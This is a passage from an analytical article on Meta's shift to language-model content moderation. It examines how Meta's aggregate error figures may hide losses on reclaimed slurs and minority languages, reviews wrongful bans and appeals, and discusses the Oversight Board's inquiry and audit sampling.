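In the last row, total mistakes fall 13%, from 400 to 348, but wrongful removals rise 43%. The phrase "when enforcing" fits the first two meanings better, though Meta's statement doesn't define the term.

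Meta also reports in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced in one quarter of 2025. This makes wrongful removals look rare, but 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. Almost any moderation system would do well by this measure, because most posts are plainly harmless.

### How an average gain can hide a loss

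The tests Meta described in March covered scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation. None covered hate speech or harassment, where research has found that models often misclassify sarcasm and reclaimed slurs.

Solicitation was one of the most successful categories. Meta says its AI caught twice as much of it as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If Meta's averages covered ten equally weighted categories, solicitation alone would account for the entire 10% gain in violations found and 6 percentage points of the 13% reduction in mistakes. Meta doesn't disclose the number of categories or their weights, and the solicitation result may come from a different round of tests.

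An average can also hide a loss within a category. Suppose that human reviewers judge 100,000 posts and get 10% of them wrong. Of these posts, 1,000 contain reclaimed slurs, and the models make three times as many mistakes on those as people do:

| Posts | Number | Reviewers' mistakes | Models' mistakes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reclaimed slurs | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | +200% |
| All others | 99,000 | 9,900 | 8,400 | −15% |
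| Total | 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,700 | −13% |

The overall change is

w × change in the small class + (1 − w) × change elsewhere

where w is the small class's share of the reviewers' mistakes, here 1%. Tripling those mistakes adds only two percentage points to the average. The models could even get all 1,000 posts wrong and still make 13% fewer mistakes overall, as long as they made 22% fewer on the rest.

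The same could happen to a language that few of Meta's users write in. The employees' complaint about languages other than English could therefore be true even if Meta's average is correct, and confirming or refuting it would require separate figures for each language.

### Who decides what was a mistake

Meta's most experienced reviewers are probably a better standard than its average ones. But if they tend to misread a dialect, a model scores higher by repeating their mistakes than by interpreting the dialect correctly. Meta doesn't report how often these reviewers agree with each other.

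Missed violations are harder to count because someone first has to find them. Meta estimates their prevalence, which is roughly how much of what people see breaks a rule. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to its use of language models.

Some of that fall could reflect a change in measurement. Meta said in March that it had begun using AI to measure prevalence too, and that its next reports would reflect this. Labelling methods have affected these figures before. Instagram's nudity prevalence "appeared to increase" in late 2025, which Meta attributed to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work. If one model looks for violations and a similar model estimates how many remain, the estimate will leave out any coded insults that both miss.

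### Bans and appeals

Many of the best-known complaints are about closed accounts. Constantin, summarizing a *New York Times* report, describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband on accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. A week after she appealed, she received an automated rejection saying she couldn't request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. Meta restored them only after the *Times* intervened.

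Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the *Times* asked about. If so, these cases aren't evidence against the new language models, but they show how hard it can be to get a wrongful ban reversed.

The errors during the fall elections are also weak evidence about language models. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta eventually said that its network security systems had reacted to a Claude tool that was reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts. If so, the suspension did not result from how a model interpreted a post.

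In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta had restricted his posts and that its automatic translation had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in comments about his opponent. Meta blamed technical errors. Brazil's electoral prosecutors objected that the errors differed between the candidates, which made that explanation less convincing.

According to Wallace, Meta told Brazil's electoral court that if its software restricted a presidential campaign's ad account, a person would check the decision within two hours. Most users can't expect such a quick human review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

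Meta says that people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's automated rejection and Constantin's report that Meta is giving AI more power over appeals. Perhaps people decide only some appeals, or approve what the software recommends. Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, found that users with disabled accounts often can't appeal at all. In other cases, he wrote, the appeal process is "opaque, impractical or unavailable" (quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI*, 2026).

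York and McSherry, writing for EFF in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), recall that the group called in 2020 for automated moderation to be temporary, highly transparent and easy to appeal. EFF now accepts that automation will stay and argues that accountability has to keep pace. Easy appeals would also make the published figures more informative, because when appealing is difficult, a drop in successful appeals could mean that Meta is making fewer mistakes or that users have given up.

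### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Board's co-chairs responded to Meta's plans within days of the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. They also warned that AI systems still have trouble with sarcasm, humor and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including those from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

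On October 1, the Board began research for a report that will advise the whole industry. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks for public comments on six subjects:

- how moderation by language models compares with older classifiers and human review
- how to route posts through the system and when to pass them to a person
- how to let models consider context without adding bias or invented facts
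- how models perform in languages with little training data, and on images, video and audio
- what to tell users about decisions, appeals and reviews
- how to test and audit these systems

The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, so it may be able to answer questions that outsiders can't. But confidentiality could limit how much evidence it can publish.

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, sent the Board a comment mainly about missed hate speech. It agrees that language models could review more posts and leave people more time for hard cases, but it worries about hatred that looks harmless without context. One Instagram video shows Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz beside the text "- 6 million" and a juice box emoji, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model that checked only the text might not flag it. CyberWell also wants platforms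 to catch violations in comments, usernames and audio, and to treat accounts with large followings like any others.

Appeals don't reveal missed abuse, so an audit would have to cover posts that Meta left up as well as those it removed. The European Union requires large platforms to report moderation data in a common format, but the title of a study by Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, suggests that the reports are still far from uniform.

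An audit would also need separate samples for small classes of posts. A random sample of 10,000 reviewed posts would contain only about 100 from a class that makes up 1% of them. If the models got 30% of those wrong, the estimated error rate for that class would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Drawing 1,000 posts from the class would reduce the margin to about three points.
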